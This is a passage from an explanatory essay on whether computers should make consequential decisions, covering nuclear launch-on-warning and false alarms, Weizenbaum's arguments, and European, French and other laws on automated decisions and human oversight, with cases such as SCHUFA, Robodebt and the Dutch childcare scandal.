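Later research supports part of what Weizenbaum wrote about the hamlets. The economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin studied the bombing in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018). In the later years of the war, a mainframe computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score between 1 and 5, then rounded the score to a whole number before printing it. Hamlets rounded into a worse category received more bombing than nearly identical hamlets rounded into a better one. Somebody still had to order each strike, but nobody had decided that a hamlet scoring 2.49 should be treated differently from one scoring 2.51, and no officer could have defended the difference, because the printout showed only the rounded scores.

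Weizenbaum's other example was the secret bombing of Cambodia by American B-52s from March 1969 to May 1970. He wrote that someone had rigged the Pentagon's computers to turn true reports of the strikes into false ones, which senior officials then believed because they came from a computer.

The journalist William Shawcross gives a different account in his history *Sideshow* (1979), which draws on Senate testimony from 1973. Major Hal Knight, who supervised a radar site in South Vietnam, testified that bombers took off for targets in South Vietnam, but a courier brought him the coordinates of the real targets in Cambodia and his crew directed the planes there. Knight then burned the papers and reported that the bombers had hit the original targets. The reports were therefore false before they reached any computer in Washington, and the computers stored and printed what people had entered.

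Weizenbaum was right that these records misled people inside the government as well as outside it. In 1973 the Pentagon gave the Senate a secret list of strikes that left out the operation, and officials explained that the staff who compiled it had used the ordinary records. Commanders had ordered their men to falsify those records, but Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, blamed the computers. Weizenbaum quoted him complaining that the military had become slaves to them.

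The Cambodia case is a poor example of an incomprehensible program because Knight understood exactly what he was doing and was troubled enough by it to write to a senator. The hamlet scores fit Weizenbaum's argument much better.

### Can a computer take the blame?

We normally blame a person for harm if they did something wrong and it led to the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that computers tend to separate these two conditions. A programmer may have made the mistake years earlier, while the officer who acted on the output made none. Several teams may also have written the program, each reusing other people's code. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the problem of many hands.

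A computer can't be sorry, pay compensation or explain itself to a widow. People may still be tempted to blame it, because it is closest to the harm and does work for which a person used to answer. John Ladd, another philosopher, argued that people only seem to delegate their responsibility when they delegate a task. He also pointed out that one person's responsibility doesn't reduce anyone else's. If a general hastily relies on a program that a programmer wrote carelessly, neither can use the other's fault as an excuse.

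An official who relies on a program that nobody understands usually knows that nobody understands it, and he is responsible for relying on it anyway. Weizenbaum's claim that responsibility disappears is therefore too strong. But other people can lose the ability to find out who made which choice and to hold them to account. This is serious, because an organisation that can't trace its mistakes will probably repeat them.

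The philosopher Arthur Kuflik thought that people could responsibly hand many tasks to computers if they kept the duty of oversight. They could keep the power to overrule the computer in each case, or they could review its record from time to time, as a patient leaves most decisions to a doctor but can change doctors. Periodic review works for a program that schedules hospital beds, but not for a decision that could start a nuclear war, because there may be nobody left to conduct the review. Oversight then depends on whether someone can step in before the missiles launch.

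### Launch on warning

Launch on warning is a plan to fire nuclear missiles after sensors detect an enemy attack but before any enemy warhead has exploded. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate once it is certain that it happened. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning (1987) explains why the quicker plan appealed to both superpowers. Newer missiles were accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their underground silos, so a country that waited might lose its silo missiles before it could fire them. Missiles on submarines at sea did not have this problem.

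A missile took about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States. Satellites could detect the heat of its engine within seconds, though computers needed a few minutes to process the data. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could pick up the missile within 15 minutes. The warnings went to NORAD, the North American air defence command, whose officers judged whether the data made sense.

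If something needed discussion, they called a conference with other command posts. The lowest level of conference was routine, with 3,703 held between January 1979 and June 1980, or nearly seven a day. A Threat Assessment Conference brought in the senior duty officers. A Missile Attack Conference would have brought in the president, but by 1987 nobody had ever called one.

After that, the president would decide and the launch crews would carry out the order. Blair (2020) points out in *Loose Cannons* that the defence secretary need not take part. Blair also lists launch on warning among the three basic wartime contingencies that American nuclear forces are still prepared for.

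If the radars confirm an attack after 15 minutes, the officers confer for three, and sending the order and firing the missiles takes five, the president has seven minutes to decide. In the 1980s Soviet leaders feared American Pershing II missiles in Europe, which could arrive in 12 minutes or less. If the Soviets needed as long as the Americans to confer, send the order and fire, their leaders would have had at most four minutes to decide, even if they acted on satellite data the moment it appeared.

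The physicist Richard Garwin, who advised the American government on defence, proposed saving time by settling the decision in advance. If the country's submarines became vulnerable, a system would be ready to launch about 50 missiles as soon as satellites detected a massive attack. National leaders would only have to confirm that the attack was under way. The missiles would fly unarmed until someone sent a coded signal to arm them, so a mistake need not destroy a city. Borning objected that the Soviet Union would see 50 missiles coming and might fire back without waiting to learn whether they were armed. The plan also dropped the existing requirement that a second kind of sensor confirm the first.

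### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a Soviet missile attack. The data came from a test tape of a simulated attack. Someone had mistakenly connected the computer running the tape to the live warning system. During the six-minute alert, ten fighter aircraft took off from bases in the United States and Canada, and the duty officers held a Threat Assessment Conference.

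At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The screens cleared, then showed missiles coming from the Soviet Union itself, and a display at the Pentagon showed another submarine attack. The duty controller in Nebraska ordered about 100 bomber crews to start their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. The senior duty officers cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds.

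NORAD left the equipment as it was, hoping the fault would recur, and it did three days later. Engineers traced it to one failed chip in a computer that passed messages from NORAD to the other command posts. This computer constantly sent filler messages to test the lines. They had the same form as a real attack message, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The failed chip put random digits where the zeros should have been.

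Ordinary error checking would probably have caught this. The sending computer could, for example, have added the digits of each message together and sent the total with it. The receiving computer would then have rejected a message that read "200 missiles" but carried a total of 0. Commercial systems already used such checks, but this system's designers had left them out.

In June 1980, the officers noticed that NORAD had detected nothing, that the numbers followed no sensible pattern and that command posts were seeing different attacks. Borning concluded that the United States was nowhere near launching its missiles in either year. The procedures gave people enough time to notice that something was wrong, and a real attack would also have had to appear on independent sensors.

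But 1979 and 1980 were fairly calm compared with a nuclear crisis. Borning thought officers would be slower to suspect a computer fault if they already expected an attack. One night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were an escort for Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble and the fleet was on exercise. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared the reports would set off NATO's war plan, which at the time meant a single massive nuclear attack.

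Each side could also see some of what the other did. If Soviet officers had noticed 100 bombers starting their engines, they might have raised their own readiness, which would have given the Americans a real warning. When a reporter asked an assistant defence secretary whether a false alarm could start such a chain, he replied, "I'm going to duck that question". The Pentagon said it saw no rise in Soviet readiness in response to the June 1980 alarm.

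### Why nobody can test it

On 5 October 1960, a new radar station at Thule in Greenland falsely reported a massive Soviet attack, with a certainty of 99.9% according to Borning. The equipment was working, but it had picked up radar echoes from the rising moon. Smith recounts in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that the officers doubted the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

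Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at Xerox and Stanford, used the moon to explain why mathematics can't make such a system safe. Computer scientists can sometimes prove that a program is "correct", meaning that it does what its specification requires. But a specification describes a simplified model of the world. A traffic light that detects cars by their metal may follow its specification perfectly and never turn green for a cyclist. Similarly, a proof that the Thule software handled every object in its model wouldn't have helped if the model didn't include the moon. No mathematical theory shows whether a model leaves out something that matters.

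Proofs were also far from practical for large systems. Smith noted that they covered programs of a few hundred lines, while President Reagan's proposed missile defence would need at least ten million. Proofs can now cover much bigger programs, but this doesn't affect his argument about the moon.

Engineers usually discover what they forgot by testing. In *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, a 1985 paper for an artificial intelligence conference, Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh considered what it would take to trust a computer with decisions that affect people's lives. He observed that nobody can stage a real nuclear attack to see how a launch system responds. Simulations don't solve the problem, because their designers choose which features of the world to include and are likely to forget whatever the system's designers forgot, such as the moon.

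Thompson accepted that people can safely leave some decisions to a machine. A thermostat needs to measure only the temperature, and everybody can see that almost nothing else matters. With more complicated tasks, someone can always ask "But what if…?" No specification included Khrushchev's travel plans, but the officers at the conference could see that they mattered. Thompson called this ability general intelligence and thought that any complex task with serious effects on people required it.

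Moor's test of competence asks for a record of decisions or good reasons for them, and the record here can't show much. Suppose accidental launches happen at a steady average rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in n years is

e^(−rn)

which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. The United States has had a missile warning system since 1960 and has never launched by mistake. Those 66 years are good evidence only that the rate is below 3/66, or about one accidental war every 22 years. To show in the same way that the rate was below one in 10,000 years, the system would have to run without a mistake for 30,000 years. Engineers have also replaced most of the equipment since 1960, and Borning noted that, as far as the public knew, the American and Soviet systems had never operated while both sides were on high alert.

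The argument also counts against human decision-makers, because a president cannot rehearse for a real attack either. Thompson recognised this, and doubted that any system, "human, artifact or hybrid", could reasonably be asked to decide within eight minutes whether an attack was real and whether to respond. His argument is really against the deadline, and it favours people only to the extent that they have time to think of something the designers left out.

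### Johnson's lawsuit

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, to have launch on warning declared unconstitutional. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group Smith also belonged to, supported the suit. A federal judge dismissed the case in July 1984 because it raised political issues that courts weren't competent to decide.

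Johnson appealed, and the hearing took place a year later. The transcript, *Clifford Johnson, Plaintiff-Appellant v. Caspar Weinberger, Defendant-Appellee* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, 1985), sets out two arguments. The first is that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but a launch triggered by a false warning would start one before Congress could meet. The second is that the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued that the president could not delegate this power to a computer. She conceded that Congress could fix the first problem by giving its approval, but said it couldn't fix the second. The suit covered only launches in peacetime, before anyone had confirmed that fighting had begun.

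The government's lawyer, John Penrose, said the issue was whether a court should rule on launch on warning at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. American courts leave some questions to Congress and the president, either because the Constitution assigns them to those branches or because judges have no workable legal standard for answering them. Penrose thought both reasons applied.

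One of the judges restated Johnson's case better than his lawyer had. The judge suggested that if a computer could launch missiles with no person involved, then installing the system was itself a decision to fight a nuclear war should certain events occur, and the president had made that decision without Congress. This is also the best answer to the claim that nobody is responsible for what an automatic system does, because the people who switch it on have already chosen, even though they don't know when their choice will take effect.

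The judges were less concerned about the danger of error. One thought that the ability to respond at once might deter an attack. The bench also remarked that every machine is fallible, "including automobiles". The comparison overlooks the difficulty Thompson and Smith raised. Manufacturers learn how cars fail from millions of drivers, and one crash doesn't destroy the country.

The appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 1985, but for a different reason. Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported that the judges found no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and federal courts can't give advisory opinions about policies that may not exist. The government would neither confirm nor deny its secret launch procedures, so Johnson couldn't produce the evidence the court wanted. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, had meanwhile told Congress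 that American forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning".

Johnson sued again, this time arguing that the president would have no time to decide, so the decision would in practice fall to subordinates. That suit failed too, and no American court has ruled on whether the Constitution allows the policy.

### Would people do better?

The false alarms make people look good because they are cases where people caught the mistake. A fair comparison also has to include the mistakes people have made when they had plenty of time or when their machines were accurate.

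In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet air defence had tracked the plane for more than two hours. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the plane climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, told their captain it was descending towards them. A computer acting on its own data might not have fired on that airliner.

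Automation has failed in similar circumstances. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq mistook two allied aircraft for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The batteries could identify and engage targets with little human involvement. A system that performs better under pressure than a frightened crew can still misidentify a plane, and the crew may have too little time to intervene.

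The best-known human success came on 26 September 1983, three weeks after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner, when Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He was right, and the satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile engines. But Petrov later said he hadn't been sure, and another officer might have passed the warning on, so his success doesn't prove that people are reliable.

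A program could have made Petrov's calculation or compared the inconsistent displays of June 1980 faster than a person, but only if somebody had thought of the check beforehand. People have an advantage when nobody foresaw the problem, as with the moon, but they need time to use it. Fear and fatigue reduce this advantage.

Computers can sometimes give people that time. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the leadership. Once someone had activated it in a crisis, it would look for signs of nuclear explosions and check whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and couldn't reach anyone, officers in a protected bunker would gain the authority to launch. Its defenders argued that a leader who knew retaliation was certain could wait when a doubtful warning arrived. The argument has some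 force, but Perimeter also created new dangers. For example, it might misread an earthquake and a broken cable as a nuclear attack that had destroyed Moscow.

Borning attributed the pressure to launch on warning to dependence on missiles and command posts at fixed, known locations. A country that could retaliate from submarines after an attack would have hours to work out what had happened. The extra time would help whether people or computers assessed the warning.

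### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed for the first time that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon believes China is also preparing to launch on warning, so the promise matters more than it would for a country that planned to absorb an attack before responding.

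The United States had already gone further on its own in 2022, when it promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. In December 2024 Congress added a statement of policy to the annual defence act, saying that artificial intelligence should not weaken the principle that carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

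Russia had not joined any of these commitments when Biden and Xi met. In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of using artificial intelligence in nuclear command, but neither the United States nor Russia supported it. All of these are political or policy statements, not treaties, and none provides for inspectors. Even inspectors would struggle to tell from outside whether software recommends a launch or orders one.

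The Lima statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. A government could keep to it while a program combined the satellite and radar data, estimated the chance that an attack was real and recommended a response, as long as a president approved the launch. The American promise of 2022 also covers actions critical to *informing* the decision, but it doesn't specify how much a person must do. Thompson wrote in 1985 that there is no useful supervision if someone's part is "reduced to pushing a button in response to a light". A president with seven minutes and a screen showing a 99.9% chance of attack could be in much the same position and still meet the Lima commitment.

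## A legal limit: France's 1978 law and the rules that followed

France had already made a rule about computer decisions binding in civilian life, in its data protection law of 6 January 1978. Article 2 of that law set two limits on decisions that involve assessing a person's behaviour:

- **Courts** could not base such a decision on automated processing that gives a profile of the person or their personality.
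- **Public authorities and private bodies** could not make such processing the *sole* basis of one.

A bank or a ministry could therefore use a computer profile as long as it wasn't the only basis for a decision, but a judge couldn't rely on one even alongside other evidence. Using the secret risk score from the *Loomis* case would probably have been unlawful in a French court. Article 3 also gave everyone the right to know and dispute the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

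Article 2 applied only to programs that describe someone's personality, so it didn't cover those that calculate wages or tax bills.

### Where the rule came from

In 1974 the French press revealed a government project called SAFARI, which would have identified each person by a single number in all public files, making the files easy to link. According to the *Premier rapport au Président de la République et au Parlement* (1980) of CNIL, the authority that enforces the 1978 law, people feared a "hunt for the French". The government stopped ministries from linking any more files without the prime minister's permission and set up a commission to propose rules.

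The report of the Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) said that computers had so far done little harm to freedom in France. For example, private agencies were selling employers the names of workers to distrust, but they still kept those names on paper. The report is usually named after Bernard Tricot, who led the drafting, although Bernard Chenot chaired the commission.

The commission worried more about the computer's reputation for never being wrong. A program can spot contradictory data, but it has "no capacity for surprise" when an inference is false or unfair, and whoever uses the result has an interest in treating it as authoritative. The commission thought that relying entirely on a computer to assess human situations would be an abdication. It thought computers would be useful if people used them to inform a decision and then exercised their own judgement, except where the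 decision had to be automatic anyway.

The commission also saw that a person can be formally in charge without deciding anything. Officials were starting to use large models of cities and river basins, much like Forrester's. Few of them could examine how such a model worked, so they had only common sense to challenge what looked like extensive science, and power could pass to the specialists who built it. The commission wanted those specialists to disclose their data and every step of their reasoning. It also wanted to require officials whose decisions affected people's freedoms to declare that they had used a model and answer questions from independent experts.

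The commission proposed few outright prohibitions, preferring public debate and an independent supervisory body. Parliament, especially the Senate, then amended and widened the government's bill. The version the Senate passed at first reading in the 1977–78 session already contained both halves of Article 2.

The law took full effect on 1 January 1980. That October, *Le Monde* published Lucien Kalfon's essay on "governing machines", which Pièces et main d'œuvre has reprinted. Kalfon wrote that the average French person appeared in 200 files. Each office saw only part of a person, and he feared that linking the files would produce an ideal portrait that people might feel pressure to resemble. He also worried that computers might deduce claims about people that those people had never supplied or even suspected. He wrote that a computer could already use someone's identity photograph to produce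 the one that would be taken 25 years later. Article 3 of the law gave people some protection because it let them dispute the reasoning as well as the data.

Kalfon was less sure about efficiency. Slow offices had often let people avoid the rules, and computers were making that harder, but he wondered whether those gaps in enforcement had been freedoms or only conveniences. He thought the worst danger was the belief that the machines were always right. Article 2 could do little about that belief, because an official who accepted whatever the computer printed could still sign the decision as his own.

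### From France to the rest of Europe

The European Union adopted a similar rule in its 1995 data protection directive and revised it in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

| Rule | Decisions it covers | When a computer may decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| France 1978, Article 2 | Those that assess behaviour using a profile | Never, and courts may not rely on a profile at all |
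| Directive 1995, Article 15 | Those that significantly affect someone and rest on an evaluation of, say, their work or creditworthiness | To make or carry out a contract, if the person gets what they asked for or has safeguards; or if a law with safeguards allows it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Any that have legal or similarly significant effects, with or without a profile | If a contract makes it necessary, a law with safeguards allows it, or the person explicitly consents |

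The rule now covers more decisions but has more exceptions. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can explain their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Consent is a doubtful safeguard, though, if people who refuse can't get a loan.

The European rules dropped the special ban for courts, but France kept it. The consolidated text of the *Loi relative à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (JORF, 1978) shows that in August 2004 Parliament replaced Article 2 with a clause about the law's scope. The old rule moved to Article 10 and is now in Article 47.

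In 2018 France began to let public authorities make some decisions about individuals entirely by computer. The Constitutional Council accepted this on conditions, including that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority checking and approving the changes. Wiener had given a similar warning about machines that learn.

Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, traces Europe's right to a human decision to a concern for dignity. She contrasts it with an American tradition that values full automation because computers seem fair and objective. D'Amato made the same argument for computer judges. A rule based on dignity might be justified even if the computer made fewer mistakes than people. But it does very little for a refused applicant if the human only reads out the computer's answer.

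### When a credit score is the decision

All these rules depend on what makes a decision "solely" automated. European data protection authorities said in 2018 that token gestures don't count as human involvement, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. An Amsterdam appeal court applied this in 2023, finding that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating the accounts of several drivers its software had flagged for suspected fraud.

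The EU Court of Justice ruled on a harder case in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only an outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision.

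The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would be responsible for the result, since the bureau could say it only supplied a number and the lender couldn't explain how the number was produced.

Suppose Clara applies online to borrow €10,000 for a car. A credit bureau's program gives her an 88% chance of repaying, the bank's guideline is 90%, and a clerk turns her down.

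1. **Does the refusal affect her significantly?** Yes. The GDPR's preamble uses the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
2. **Was it solely automated?** If the clerk refuses 990 of every 1,000 people who score below 90%, the score is probably the decision, whoever signed the letter. If he checks payslips and rent and lends to 300 of them, it is probably only one piece of evidence. The court gave no percentage, so a bank somewhere in between can't be sure.
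3. **Does an exception apply?** The bank could argue that it needs automatic decisions to handle its loan contracts. The bureau has no contract with Clara, so it would probably need a law that allows the scoring or her explicit consent.
4. **What can she do?** If the exception is contract or consent, she can ask for a person to look again. This helps most if she knows something the program doesn't, such as that she has paid a €400 phone bill which the bureau lists as unpaid.

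Under the French law of 1978, Clara's consent would have made no difference, because Article 2 had no exceptions. But the bank might have avoided Article 2 by having a clerk glance at her file. The European rule has exceptions, but since the SCHUFA judgment it has been harder to avoid by having a person sign off on the computer's result.

In February 2025 the court also strengthened the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a credit bureau's automated assessment. The court said she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles the program had actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. If the bureau claims that the details are a trade secret, a court or data protection authority has to see them and weigh the bureau's interest in secrecy against the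 customer's right to an explanation.

### Does requiring a human work?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the computer didn't flag it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid noticed 97% of the important events. Students with an aid noticed only 59% of the same events when it failed to alert them. When the aid recommended an action that their instruments showed to be wrong, they took it about two-thirds of the time.

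Wrong suggestions from a computer can mislead professionals too. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists a set of mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced group rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right, but about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

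A reviewer can therefore make a system less accurate. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 loans and 50 of the refusals are mistakes. A reviewer who catches 20% of the mistakes corrects 10 of them. If he also wrongly reverses 2% of the 950 correct refusals, he adds 19 new mistakes, and the total rises from 50 to 59. Reviewing only the cases where an applicant objects may work better, because somebody like Clara can supply a fact that wasn't in the file. But many applicants won't know that they can object.

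Three experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in the Netherlands, published in 2023, suggest that people are no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from a person or a program. The 1,345 civil servants in the last experiment did not show this pattern, but they took part soon after a national scandal over biased benefit decisions, which may have made them careful.

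If people defer to any confident adviser, replacing the program with a human expert wouldn't remove the problem. The law would still need to address deference to programs, because one program can advise every office in the country at once.

A reviewer may also fail to notice discrimination. In a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a program that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

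Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Drawing on earlier research of this kind, he concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require, which is to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. He also argued that the policies make it easier to adopt bad algorithms, since an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. That official then takes the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing.

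Green still wanted people involved, but he proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the task at all and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve it. This seems right for a program that will decide a hundred thousand claims, but it would be a lot of work for a village council buying software to schedule inspections.

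Lawmakers often try to fix a program's weaknesses by adding a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A person and a machine together may have the weaknesses of both, rather than the strengths the lists suggest, if the program can't recognise an unusual case and the person has stopped looking for one. Jones compares laws that add a person to the "ironies" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Bainbridge found that automation meant to help factory operators could make their work harder, because they still had to handle rare emergencies but no longer got the daily practice that would have prepared them.

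### What people did and didn't stop in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated a decision that people had previously made. The welfare agency had long compared the earnings benefit claimants reported with their tax records, and its officers investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year. From 2016 an online system took over most of this work, and at its height it sent about 20,000 letters a week.

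The system spread a person's yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student received benefits for the first half of the year, when she earned nothing, and then earned A$26,000 in the second half. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400, she appears to have been overpaid by A$300 in each of 13 fortnights, and she gets a bill for A$3,900 when she owes nothing. To prove this, she might have to find payslips from a job she left years ago.

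The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to refunds and compensation in 2020 and to another A$475 million in compensation in 2025.

In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging would be unlawful unless Parliament changed the law. Frontline staff complained that the debts were wrong. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in five cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against his rulings or change the scheme, and it did not renew his appointment that September. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't cite his rulings. The government abandoned averaging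 only in November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

A human reviewer could have prevented many of the false debts by asking people like the student when they had worked, but only if the job included asking. A reviewer who was only allowed to check the arithmetic would have confirmed the bill for A$3,900. In 2015, before the online system was ready, officers applied averaging by hand, and the method was still unlawful.

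The French wording of 1978 probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt, because dividing an annual income by 26 doesn't produce a personality profile. Article 22 of the GDPR does cover decisions of this kind, and a government would need a law that allowed it to automate them and included safeguards. Australia's government went ahead with Robodebt after being told that it lacked a legal basis.

The Netherlands kept people in the process and still did great harm. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a program to pick out childcare benefit claims that were likely to contain mistakes, and for a time it gave foreign nationals higher risk scores. An official checked each selected claim by hand but wasn't told why the program had chosen it. Officials also demanded all of a year's benefits back, often tens of thousands of euros, over small errors such as a missing signature, and the highest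 administrative court upheld this until 2019. The program helped choose whom to investigate, but people wrote the repayment rule, applied it and defended it in court. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

### The rules in late 2026

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act classes programs that assess people's creditworthiness, choose job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits as "high-risk". Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use them must assign that oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it. Under the Act, the overseer should also be aware of automation bias, though awareness of a bias doesn't necessarily reduce it. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into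 Force* (July 2026) that they now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for the remaining high-risk systems, mostly parts of regulated products such as machinery.

In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The draft would let a company use the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. If the draft became law, Clara's bank could rely on the exception more easily.

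From 20 November 2026, EU consumer credit law will let borrowers ask for a human to explain and review any assessment of their creditworthiness that involves automated processing. Clara won't have to show that the score was decisive, so the clerk's 990 refusals will matter much less.

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows solely automated decisions unless they use sensitive information, such as a person's health or religion. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations must tell people about such a decision and let them comment, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. In practice, this shifts much of the work to the person affected, who has to notice the decision and object.

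In 2026 California moved the other way for workers by banning firing decisions made by AI alone. The ban is much closer to Article 2 than to Illinois's ban on AI therapy, because employers can still use a program's advice. It also raises the old question of how much a manager has to do before the decision is his.

California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement fairly precisely in separate rules on automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing, which businesses must follow from January 2027. The person involved must know how to interpret the program's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules don't require a business to show that its reviewers ever catch a mistake, which is the evidence Green wanted before anyone relied on human reviewers.

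## General rules for what computers should not decide

Most of these laws regulate how a person takes part in a computer's decision. Apart from a few bans, such as France's ban on profiles in court, they don't identify decisions that people should keep however good computers become. Weizenbaum and Moor each looked for a general rule to identify such decisions. Weizenbaum began with kinds of work he found intolerable for computers to do, while Moor began with the consequences of letting a computer decide.

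### What Weizenbaum would have renounced

Towards the end of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum described the projects he thought computer scientists should refuse or avoid:

- Projects that attack life itself. He thought the very idea of them should disgust any civilised person, and his example was a proposal to connect an animal's visual system and brain to a computer.
- Projects that substitute a computer for a person in work that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love".
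- Projects with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee. His example was speech recognition.

He was less strict about side effects than about the other two. Computer scientists could take on a project with side effects after very careful thought, but only if it met a pressing human need that they couldn't easily meet another way.

Disgust is a poor guide by itself. It can warn people of a wrong before they can explain it, but it has also led them to condemn harmless things, such as marriage between people of different races. Researchers kept connecting animals' brains to computers, and since 2004 implants that grew out of this work have let some paralysed people move a cursor by trying to move a hand. Someone may still object that the animals suffered, but people can state that objection and weigh it against the benefits. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes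 finds Weizenbaum eloquent on the need for moral limits to science but weaker on where to set them.

The rule about respect, understanding and love clearly covers therapy, but it's hard to tell where it stops. A nurse needs all three, and a good bank clerk shows some respect and understanding when he turns down a loan application. If the rule covers all work that involves any of these things, it forbids even cash machines, which do work that bank clerks used to do. If it covers only work that consists mainly of them, it applies to little beyond friendship, bringing up children and parts of therapy.

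The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976), a Nobel laureate who had worked on DENDRAL, accepted part of Weizenbaum's case in a review he wrote for *The New York Times*. He agreed that compassion and judgement depend on the lifelong experience of being human and having "shared love". But he added that we should make equally sure that the people we trust for moral leadership have learned from that experience.

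### What happened to speech recognition

In the 1970s the American defence department was funding research on speech recognition. *And finally …*, a set of University of St Andrews lecture slides about Weizenbaum's book, lists three of his worries about the technology: it might be too expensive even for a large hospital, the navy might use it to control ships by voice, and listening machines might monitor telephones.

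McCarthy accused Weizenbaum of claiming that the department funded the research to spy on phone calls. Weizenbaum denied saying this, though he did believe that governments would use the research that way. He cited a newspaper report from August 1975 that the National Security Agency was already using computers to sort through nearly all cables and telex messages leaving the United States. He thought the agency left out telephone calls only because its computers couldn't yet understand speech.

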